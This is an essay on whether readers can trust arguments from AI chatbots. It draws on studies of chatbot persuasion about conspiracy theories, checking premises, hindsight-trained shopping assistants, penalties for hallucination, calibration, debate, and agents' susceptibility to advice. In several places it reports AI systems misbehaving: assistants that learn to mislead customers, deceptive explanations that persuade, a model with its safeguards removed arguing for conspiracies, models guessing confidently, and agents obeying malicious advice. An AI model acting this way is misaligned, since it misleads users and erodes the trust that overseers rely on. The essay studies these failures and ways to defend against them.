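If a speaker's reasons are good enough, a listener may not need to know who he is or what he would lose by being wrong. This is probably the most serious objection to the case against human defences. A machine arguer gives reasons as well as assertions, and a reader who can judge those reasons for herself has little need for accountability cues. The objection conflicts with Premise 6, which is that checking the content does not make up for the missing cues.

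### Grice's exception

The philosopher Paul Grice thought that when a speaker tells a listener something, part of her reason for believing it is that she recognizes what he intends. Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with a seashell. If the speaker shows the listener a shell in his pocket, she believes it is there because she can see it. If he only says it is there, she believes it because he said so, and by saying so he has committed himself to the claim being true.

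Grice noticed that arguments don't fit this pattern. Someone who argues "p, q, therefore r" wants his audience to believe r because it follows from p and q, not because they trust him. Grice mentioned the case only in passing and kept his analysis. Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson later treated arguing as a mixture of telling and showing, because the speaker both states his conclusion and lets the audience see that it follows.

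Suppose the neighbour tells the woman with the old boiler that a heat pump would cost her £6,000 after the grant and save her £600 a year, so it would pay for itself in ten years. She can do the division herself, and she would get the same answer if a chatbot had given her the figures.

### Arguing with conspiracy believers

People who believe conspiracy theories are a hard test for this view, because many psychologists have thought that evidence doesn't change their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested that earlier corrections had failed because they lacked depth and didn't address each person's own reasons. Committed believers often know long lists of supposed evidence that a sceptic may not be able to answer, but a chatbot might be able to answer every item.

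The Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* covers a study of 2,190 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then a chatbot tried to talk them out of it. These tailored conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers found that 99% of a sample of the chatbot's arguments were true.

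In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then investigated which parts of the conversation had made the difference. In their first experiment, 1,290 believers rated their theory from 0 to 100 before and after one of several versions of the dialogue.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original form | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
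| Chatbot told to keep its messages short | 13.8 points |
| Participants told the exchange was a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants told the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly weaker than the original. In that version, the chatbot still said the theory was false but relied on stories and sympathy, for instance by asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. This was close to a bare assertion from a friendly source, and it had about a third of the original's effect.

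In a second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, a single tailored message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on building rapport or wearing people down over several rounds. When asked what had persuaded them, most participants in the first experiment who had changed their minds mentioned facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the chatbot's expertise or trustworthiness.

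The first experiment could reliably detect only changes that removed more than half of the effect, so it could have missed a modest contribution from the source. The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, citations and reasoning together, so we can't tell how much each mattered.

### The same dialogue from a human expert

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Both groups were actually talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject fell by about 5. The label made no significant difference to either drop.

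In their comments afterwards, 45% of participants in the expert condition clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that a human expert who could assemble the same facts would do equally well, as one would expect from Grice's remark.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with a different result. People discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that was labelled either an AI or a human and followed the same instructions in both cases. Belief fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so medical expertise can't explain the advantage. The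 researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people might see a machine as neutral, but participants thought the human was more neutral.

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have removed some of the more suspicious participants from one group only. The excluded people were similar to the others in age, education and initial belief, but not in gender. If the result is sound, the difference from Boissin's may come from the topic, since people care more about their health than about who shot Kennedy. People may also have become warier of chatbots in the meantime. Suspicion of political bias also seems to matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a treatment that lowered participants' ratings of a model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations.

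Neither label experiment tested accountability, because participants had no way to find or penalise the supposed human. Boissin and colleagues' result may have occurred because participants judged the reasons without relying on the source, or because they trusted an unnamed expert and an AI about equally and accepted the facts from both without checking them.

### Taking the premises on trust

Sperber and colleagues use an example to show when an argument still depends on trust in the speaker. Andy says that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. If Andy has noticed the visits himself, he only has to see that they suggest a girlfriend, and Barbara's reliability makes no difference. If he hasn't noticed them, he will probably take her word for it. His conclusion then depends on her honesty as much as if she had simply told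 him that Steve has a girlfriend.

The heat-pump calculation has the same weakness. The woman can divide £6,000 by £600, but she may have no idea whether the pump would save her £600 a year.

Most of the facts the chatbots gave in the conspiracy dialogues were probably new to readers. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, about 47% of the claims were specific factual claims, such as that steel had reached 1,000°C according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Only about 4% were reasoning, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep a fake moon landing secret for 50 years. A reader can assess the point about the moon landing by thinking it through, but to accept the temperature of the steel, she has to trust the institute and trust that the chatbot reported its finding correctly.

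People who trusted AI more changed their minds more. Across three experiments, the dialogue's effect grew by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust. But the effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average, so general distrust of AI didn't stop them from accepting particular facts.

Some participants who resisted persuasion objected to the source of the facts. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) quotes from the transcripts of the 2024 study. One participant told the chatbot that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Another was reluctant to trust official government sources. These people may have followed the reasoning and rejected it because they didn't believe the premises. Wardle and colleagues argue that experiments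 that measure only the change in belief miss such judgments about the source.

Readers seem better at spotting bad reasoning than false premises. In an experiment with 1,192 participants, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that an AI's deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones. The deceptive explanations were less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from them.

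The clearest evidence comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 2,724 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told GPT-4o to argue either for or against it. With the standard version of the model, belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against, and the difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The model's claims in favour of conspiracies were less accurate, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 89 for its claims against them, but participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as slightly stronger.

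Arguing for the truth did produce large shifts more often in an earlier experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% when it argued for it.

In a third experiment, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Accuracy rose to about 90 both for and against conspiracies. Arguments against conspiracies worked about as well as before, but arguments for them raised belief by only 4.8 points. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of those conversations, but the effect was also much smaller in the rest.

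Grice's remark therefore describes these readers quite well, since they responded to what the premises seemed to support, but they couldn't reliably tell which premises were false. Premise 6 is too pessimistic about inferences, which readers can often judge for themselves, but it is largely right about facts they know nothing about.

### One false premise in ten

Suppose the case for the heat pump has ten factual premises, including some about the house, the price of electricity, the grant and the pump's output in freezing weather. Nine are true, but the one about the grant is false because the grant closed last month. If the woman checks two premises at random, there is a four in five chance that she will find both true, and she may then trust the other eight more than she should.

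In practice she would check whatever looked odd or was easy to compare with her own bills, so her chance of catching the false premise would be better than one in five if it looked odd and worse if it looked ordinary. An undetected error ruins the argument if the conclusion needs all ten premises, but if they are separate reasons to buy a heat pump, she still has the other nine.

Now suppose the neighbour makes this argument. He doesn't know which two premises she will check, so she has a one-in-five chance of catching any false one immediately. With the figures used earlier for repeated dealings, her future trust is worth 9 to him, so that chance deters him from any falsehood worth up to 1.8. The chance that she finds out later, when she applies for the grant, deters him further. Her two checks therefore give her some assurance about the eight premises she leaves alone, much as occasional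 ticket inspections make most passengers buy a ticket. If she checks two premises in a chatbot's answer, she learns about those two, but the prospect of her checks didn't make anyone more careful about the other eight.

How much this assures her depends on how much more careful the neighbour is. If he gets each premise wrong 2% of the time, and errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that all eight unchecked premises are true. With a source that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance is 43%. But a source can have a low error rate without fearing blame. The fact-check of the 2024 dialogues suggests that a chatbot could be wrong only 1% of the time. At that rate, the chance would be 92%, and she would be safer relying on the chatbot than on the neighbour.

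She would still need to know which kind of source she had, and she can learn very little about that from two checks. If she began by thinking the 2% source and the 10% source equally likely, finding two true premises would raise the probability that she had the better one from 50% to only 54%. A long record would help more if it came from similar use. GPT-4o was noticeably less accurate when the researchers told it to argue for conspiracies, and a reader usually can't see what instructions a chatbot has received.

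### More claims than a reader can check

Machines can make this problem worse by making so many claims. The original dialogue in *Just the Facts* contained about 26 claims per conversation, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues counted about 40 in theirs. If one of 40 claims is false, a reader who checks two at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it.

If the number of false claims grows in proportion to the total, though, her chance of finding at least one hardly changes. It is about 19% with four false claims among 40, compared with 20% with one among ten. But she misses 3.8 false claims on average instead of 0.8. The extra claims do her little harm if a single error makes her reject the whole argument, but a lot of harm if she rejects only the false claim she caught and believes the rest.

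A single error is harder to respond to when its source is a machine. A false statement from a neighbour suggests that he was careless or dishonest, and so gives us a reason to doubt the rest of what he says. A machine's errors may be scattered less predictably, as Magnus found with ChatGPT's answers about philosophy.

False claims may also increase faster than the total number of claims, since the 2025 Hackenburg study found that pressing models for more facts made them less accurate. But a machine can sometimes persuade people with fewer facts. The short version of the conspiracy dialogue had about 18 claims and was at least as effective as the original. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, machines lost their lead over coached debaters when their messages were shorter and slower.

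### Looking claims up and asking questions

A reader can check a claim against what she already knows, look it up, or ask the model to defend it. Kubsch distinguishes an automatic check, which compares a claim with existing knowledge, from deliberately consulting a textbook, a teacher or other sources. The automatic check takes almost no effort. He cites research in which readers slowed down at claims that contradicted what they knew, even when their task was to ignore the contradiction. A reader who deliberately checks every claim repeats the work she wanted the machine to do for her. At three minutes per claim, checking 40 would take two hours.

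Asking the model for further support is quicker, but it may not help much, because a person may only receive more claims that she can't check. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants could send up to ten messages and challenge anything they doubted, and many still became more convinced of a conspiracy theory.

Good corrections work when people receive them. After the conversations in favour of conspiracies, participants had a second conversation in which the model rebutted the false claims from the first. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 14.6 points, to below its starting level. However, the researchers had also told participants that the first chatbot misled them, so some of the drop may reflect distrust of that source. Participants also hadn't needed to find the errors themselves, which is the laborious part.

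Checking facts one at a time offers little protection against an argument that misleads with true ones. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy still rose by between 8 and 13 points, depending on the experiment. The model had selected suggestive facts and left out the context, so a reader who looked up every premise might find nothing wrong. Human accountability also helps less here, because people who hint at something false lose less of their reputation than people who state it.

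Looking things up works best when the conclusion depends on a few public facts. The woman can find out in minutes whether the grant still exists, and without it the £6,000 price is wrong. Checking two premises that would change her decision is worth much more than checking two at random. She can't look up how a new model of pump will perform in its tenth winter, so she still has to decide whom to trust about that.

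## Ways to make machine error costly and visible to the listener

Any proposal for making machine arguers easier to trust can be judged by whether a false claim would hurt someone who could have prevented it, and whether the reader can see that it would. A woman who can't find out how a new heat pump will perform in its tenth winter could ask a chatbot more safely if both were true. A penalty she can't see may improve the answers, but it won't help her tell a reliable source from an unreliable one. A visible sign of accountability with no penalty behind it is no better than the business card that persuaded Mercier to hand over twenty euros.

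### Ratings that wait for the outcome

Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants that learned to mislead customers who rated them too early. The researchers' remedy is hindsight feedback, in which the rater learns the outcome before giving a rating. Waiting for real outcomes would take too long, and letting people make bad purchases for training would be hard to justify, so a second language model simulates the outcome. A simulated customer buys a television on the assistant's advice, finds out whether it has the 8K screen she wanted, and then rates the conversation.

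The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to remove the incentive to exaggerate. An assistant can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, but the simulator works out the result without receiving the conversation. It may be wrong about the television, but not because of anything the assistant said.

Liang and colleagues tested two versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online. Participants shopped for a product with a required feature and rated the assistant. Those who bought something then learned whether it had the feature, and everyone rated the assistant again.

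| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing scores 0 on this scale, so people who used the first assistant would have been better off not buying. Hindsight training clearly helped, and it does penalise false claims, though only in the weak sense that the assistant is adjusted in response to them. But customers rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought.

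The participants chose their questions from a short menu and read prewritten replies, so the results may not carry over to free conversation. Televisions are also an easy case because the researchers had a table of every product's features. No such data exist on how long new heat pumps will last, so a simulator would have to guess and would reward assistants for agreeing with its guesses.

### Penalties for confident errors

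In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave a model no credit for answering "I don't know". On such tests, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains.

They propose adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

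q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when q is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point if the target is 50% and 9 points if it is 90%.

A companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns below show those results per 100 questions under different penalties.

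| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −651 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −212 |

With no penalty, the model that is wrong almost three times as often comes out ahead. (Both might have answered differently if the instructions had mentioned a penalty.)

Vempala, a co-author of the paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Researchers have since used such penalties in training. An early attempt to make one model follow any confidence target failed. The model made errors at about the same rate whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The training method compares several answers to the same question and rescales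 their rewards so that the spread is always the same. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no extra effect.

He and colleagues subtracted the average but didn't divide, so wrong answers stay at −1 with the small penalty and −5 with the large one. Penalties become very large as the target approaches 100%, so they scaled down both rewards and penalties for high targets, more strongly as training went on. This scaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile.

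When the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their small model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. These are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The model still fell short of the 90% target, so a user who expected one wrong answer in ten would get nearly two.

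Penalties can also make training collapse, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). If a model declines a question on every attempt, every attempt scores 0, so the model has no difference in scores to learn from. In *CalibraRL* (2026), every wrong answer loses at least 1 point, and confident wrong answers lose more. Human advisers similarly lose more trust when they were confident in advice that fails.

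Of these training methods, putting a target in the question is the most visible to the reader, because she can set the target herself. But she has to trust the developer's claim that the model learned to respect it during training. The method also needs questions with known answers. He et al. trained on 30,000 of them, half in mathematics.

### A person who answers for the text

A person can visibly stake their reputation on machine text by signing it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) state that they used generative AI to help create coding problems, edit software and format references. They say they checked the datasets, code and references themselves and take responsibility for everything in the paper. Readers know their names and universities, so a false claim could damage the careers of all four.

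A signature is most useful when it makes the signer check. Suppose a heating engineer sends customers reports drafted by a model. Checking a report costs him £20 of his time and catches 80% of serious errors, and each error that gets through costs him £300 on average. If 10% of drafts contain a serious error, checking saves him an average of £24 per report, so he checks, and 2% of his reports go out with a serious error. If a better model halves the error rate in drafts, checking saves him only £12, so he stops, and 5% of his reports go out with a serious error. The better model leaves his customers worse off, and they can't tell from his signature that he has stopped checking.

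He would go on checking if each error cost him more than £500. A statement of what he checked, like the one by Robinson and colleagues, would also tell customers more than his name alone, because if it were false, someone could later prove he had lied. It is less clear how much such statements affect readers' judgment. In the label experiments, the word "human" alone made people trust comments more and read them faster, so a name might reassure readers without making them better at spotting errors.

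### Making the developer pay

Legal liability puts the cost on a company, as when the tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misled. Liability would change a developer's incentives most for unusual questions. Few people notice those errors, so few cancel their subscriptions, but damages also depend on how much harm each error does. In the earlier example, an error that appeared in 50 answers cost the developer only £10 in cancelled subscriptions. Suppose a wrong pump costs its buyer £3,000 and one buyer in a hundred wins this amount from the developer. Each false answer then costs the developer £30 on average, and the 50 answers together cost £1,500.

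But the buyer has to discover the error, connect it with the chatbot's answer and think it worth suing over. The developer may also have a good defence if it warned her that the chatbot makes mistakes. The developer could respond to the risk by checking the chatbot's answers about heat pumps, but it would be cheaper to add another warning or make the chatbot refuse to discuss them.

Few users know what a court would award them, so liability is a weak cue even where it is a real cost to the company. An on-screen promise to pay £500 for a wrong answer about pump size would be much easier to understand. A company could afford that promise only if its answers were usually right, and a human installer's guarantee is informative for the same reason.

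### Sources and stated confidence

A citation can direct the reader to a source that is accountable for what it publishes, such as a government office with a page about heat-pump grants, but it doesn't penalize the model for a false claim. The link also makes a false claim easier to catch, though readers still have to open it to see whether it supports the answer. Kalai and colleagues note that giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

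A model's answer could also include the probability that it is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model assigned to them. Steyvers calls the disconnect between the two the calibration gap (UC Irvine, 2025). The paper also measures a discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well the model's probabilities and people's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People who trust every answer a little too much can have a calibration gap even if they distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as the model does.

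In their experiments, 301 Americans read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions. With the models' normal explanations, people overestimated their accuracy. Other explanations came in three lengths and opened with one of three levels of certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people overestimated its accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

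Wording that varies with the model's confidence is more useful than a general warning that chatbots make mistakes, because it can help people choose between two answers. A general warning can make people more cautious, but it applies equally to every answer.

The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the benefit may be smaller in everyday use. The benefit also depends on how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Their stated confidence would therefore mislead people most on hard questions, where people need the most help.

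Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. They also describe research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. A percentage is less vague, but it can suggest more precision than the model has.

A model risks nothing by stating 90% confidence. The number becomes more like a commitment if training has penalised confident errors, or if someone has agreed to pay when more than one in ten answers marked 90% are wrong.

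### An opponent with a reason to find errors

The woman choosing a heat pump could also ask a second model to attack the first one's case. If she checked two of the case's ten premises at random, she would probably miss the false one about the grant. The second model could go through all ten and send her the notice that the grant has ended, leaving her one claim to check.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models through debate. Two models argue for opposite answers, a judge picks a winner, and the winner earns the reward. A model that makes a false claim risks losing the reward if its opponent can expose it. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 88% of the time after following a debate between two models that had the text, compared with 60% without help. Both models were far weaker than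 current ones, so this result is now mostly of historical interest.

The corrections in the later work on conspiracy theories tested only the rebuttal part of debate, and participants knew that the first chatbot had misled them. In a real debate, the reader wouldn't know which side to distrust.

Debate penalizes false claims more visibly than training does, because the reader sees them refuted. But the opposing model is also rewarded for convincing the judge, so even when it finds no error, it gains by casting doubt on a true claim. If both models have learned the same misconception about heat pumps, it may also go unchallenged.

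### A machine reader that weighs motives

Instead of judging an argument herself, a reader could have another model consider who is making it and why. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with a mathematical model of a sensible listener. This listener assumes that a speaker values each outcome at

R = λ · R(listener) + (1 − λ) · R(speaker),

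where R(listener) and R(speaker) are what each of them would gain, and λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a wholly generous one. She then works backwards from the recommendation to how good the product probably is. A close friend with a small commission should convince her more than a stranger with a large one.

In short invented scenarios about finance, property and medicine, models that answered without lengthy reasoning made judgments that correlated with the sensible listener's at more than 0.78. Models designed to reason at length did worse, at 0.32 to 0.72. On 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to distracting details. A prompt that emphasised the speaker's intentions and incentives substantially improved the models' judgments.

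Robinson and colleagues studied agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose a safe repair for a piece of software. Without advice, they succeeded about 71% of the time. Another model, GPT-5, then gave them either helpful or malicious advice.

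| Protection | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| A warning that the advice might be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| A separate evaluation of the advice | 67% | 74% |

The agents could tell good advice from bad when the researchers asked them to score it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the actions recommended by malicious advice averaged −0.47 and those recommended by helpful advice averaged 0.54. But the agents didn't use this ability when they acted. Robinson and colleagues suggest that approval training may be partly responsible, because it rewards models for going along with what people say.

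The separate evaluation keeps the adviser's words away from the decision. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends, a second scores that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. A formula then weighs trust in the adviser, which starts at 0.5, against the agent's own ability. If a first recommendation receives a positive score v, trust rises to 0.5 + v²/4, so an agent with an ability of 0.7 will drop its own choice for the adviser's only if v is above about 0.89. This high threshold protects the agent well from bad advice, but it also explains why the agents lost most of the benefit of good advice.

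The experiments used only 24 tasks, and no human relied on the results. A machine reader might still help someone deciding about a heat pump by showing her a score and the reasons for it. A manipulative speaker would then lose sales. But she would have to trust the machine reader, which has as little to lose as the chatbot did.

### Learning to discount machine text

Maynard thinks people might learn to treat machine text with more caution, as they learned to distrust advertising. Shoppers can learn that distrust from products that disappoint them. They can also reason that the advertiser wants to sell them something, which makes them wary of claims they have never tested.

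People respond to a machine's errors when they find out about them. In the quiz experiment, people who had resisted one of Claude's false arguments were less likely to follow Claude later. In the shopping experiment, ratings of the misleading assistant fell by more than a point after customers learned what they had bought. Before that, their ratings were not significantly related to how good their choices were.

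An error a user never discovers can't make her more careful, because it looks to her like a right answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and she notices a quarter of its errors. Out of 100 answers, she counts 5 as wrong and the other 95 as right, including 15 that were wrong. She concludes the model is 95% accurate, and after 1,000 answers she will be even surer of it. If a new version makes half as many errors but she notices only a tenth of them, she will think it is 99% accurate when the true figure is 90%.

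Listeners never discover some errors. In the shopping experiment, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so those whom the assistant had wrongly discouraged from buying a good product never found out.

The errors a user does notice will mostly be in subjects she knows, and she may draw the wrong lesson from them. According to MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, people form beliefs about what a model knows as they do about other people. If a friend is fussy about grammar, they expect him to write good sentences too. A user who finds a model reliable on spreadsheets may also trust it on heating, although a model's abilities don't necessarily go together as a person's do.

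People can get around some of these problems by learning from journalists and researchers, who can check answers that ordinary users can't. Users could learn that longer explanations aren't more accurate, for instance, or that models are most overconfident on hard questions, without having to catch the errors themselves. Knowing a machine's purpose also helps. The campaign chatbot lost about half its influence when people saw its instructions. But people who learn only that machines are unreliable will reject more true claims along with the false ones.

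Such lessons may not spread quickly enough. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out that machines can easily produce fluent, confident statements with "weak coupling to verification or reputational consequences". They ask when a society of people and machines would become more vigilant, and when it would settle for text that merely sounds right. They suggest that how long people wait for feedback may matter. For example, if a chatbot recommends a heat pump that fails in its tenth winter, the owner will probably be using a different chatbot by then.
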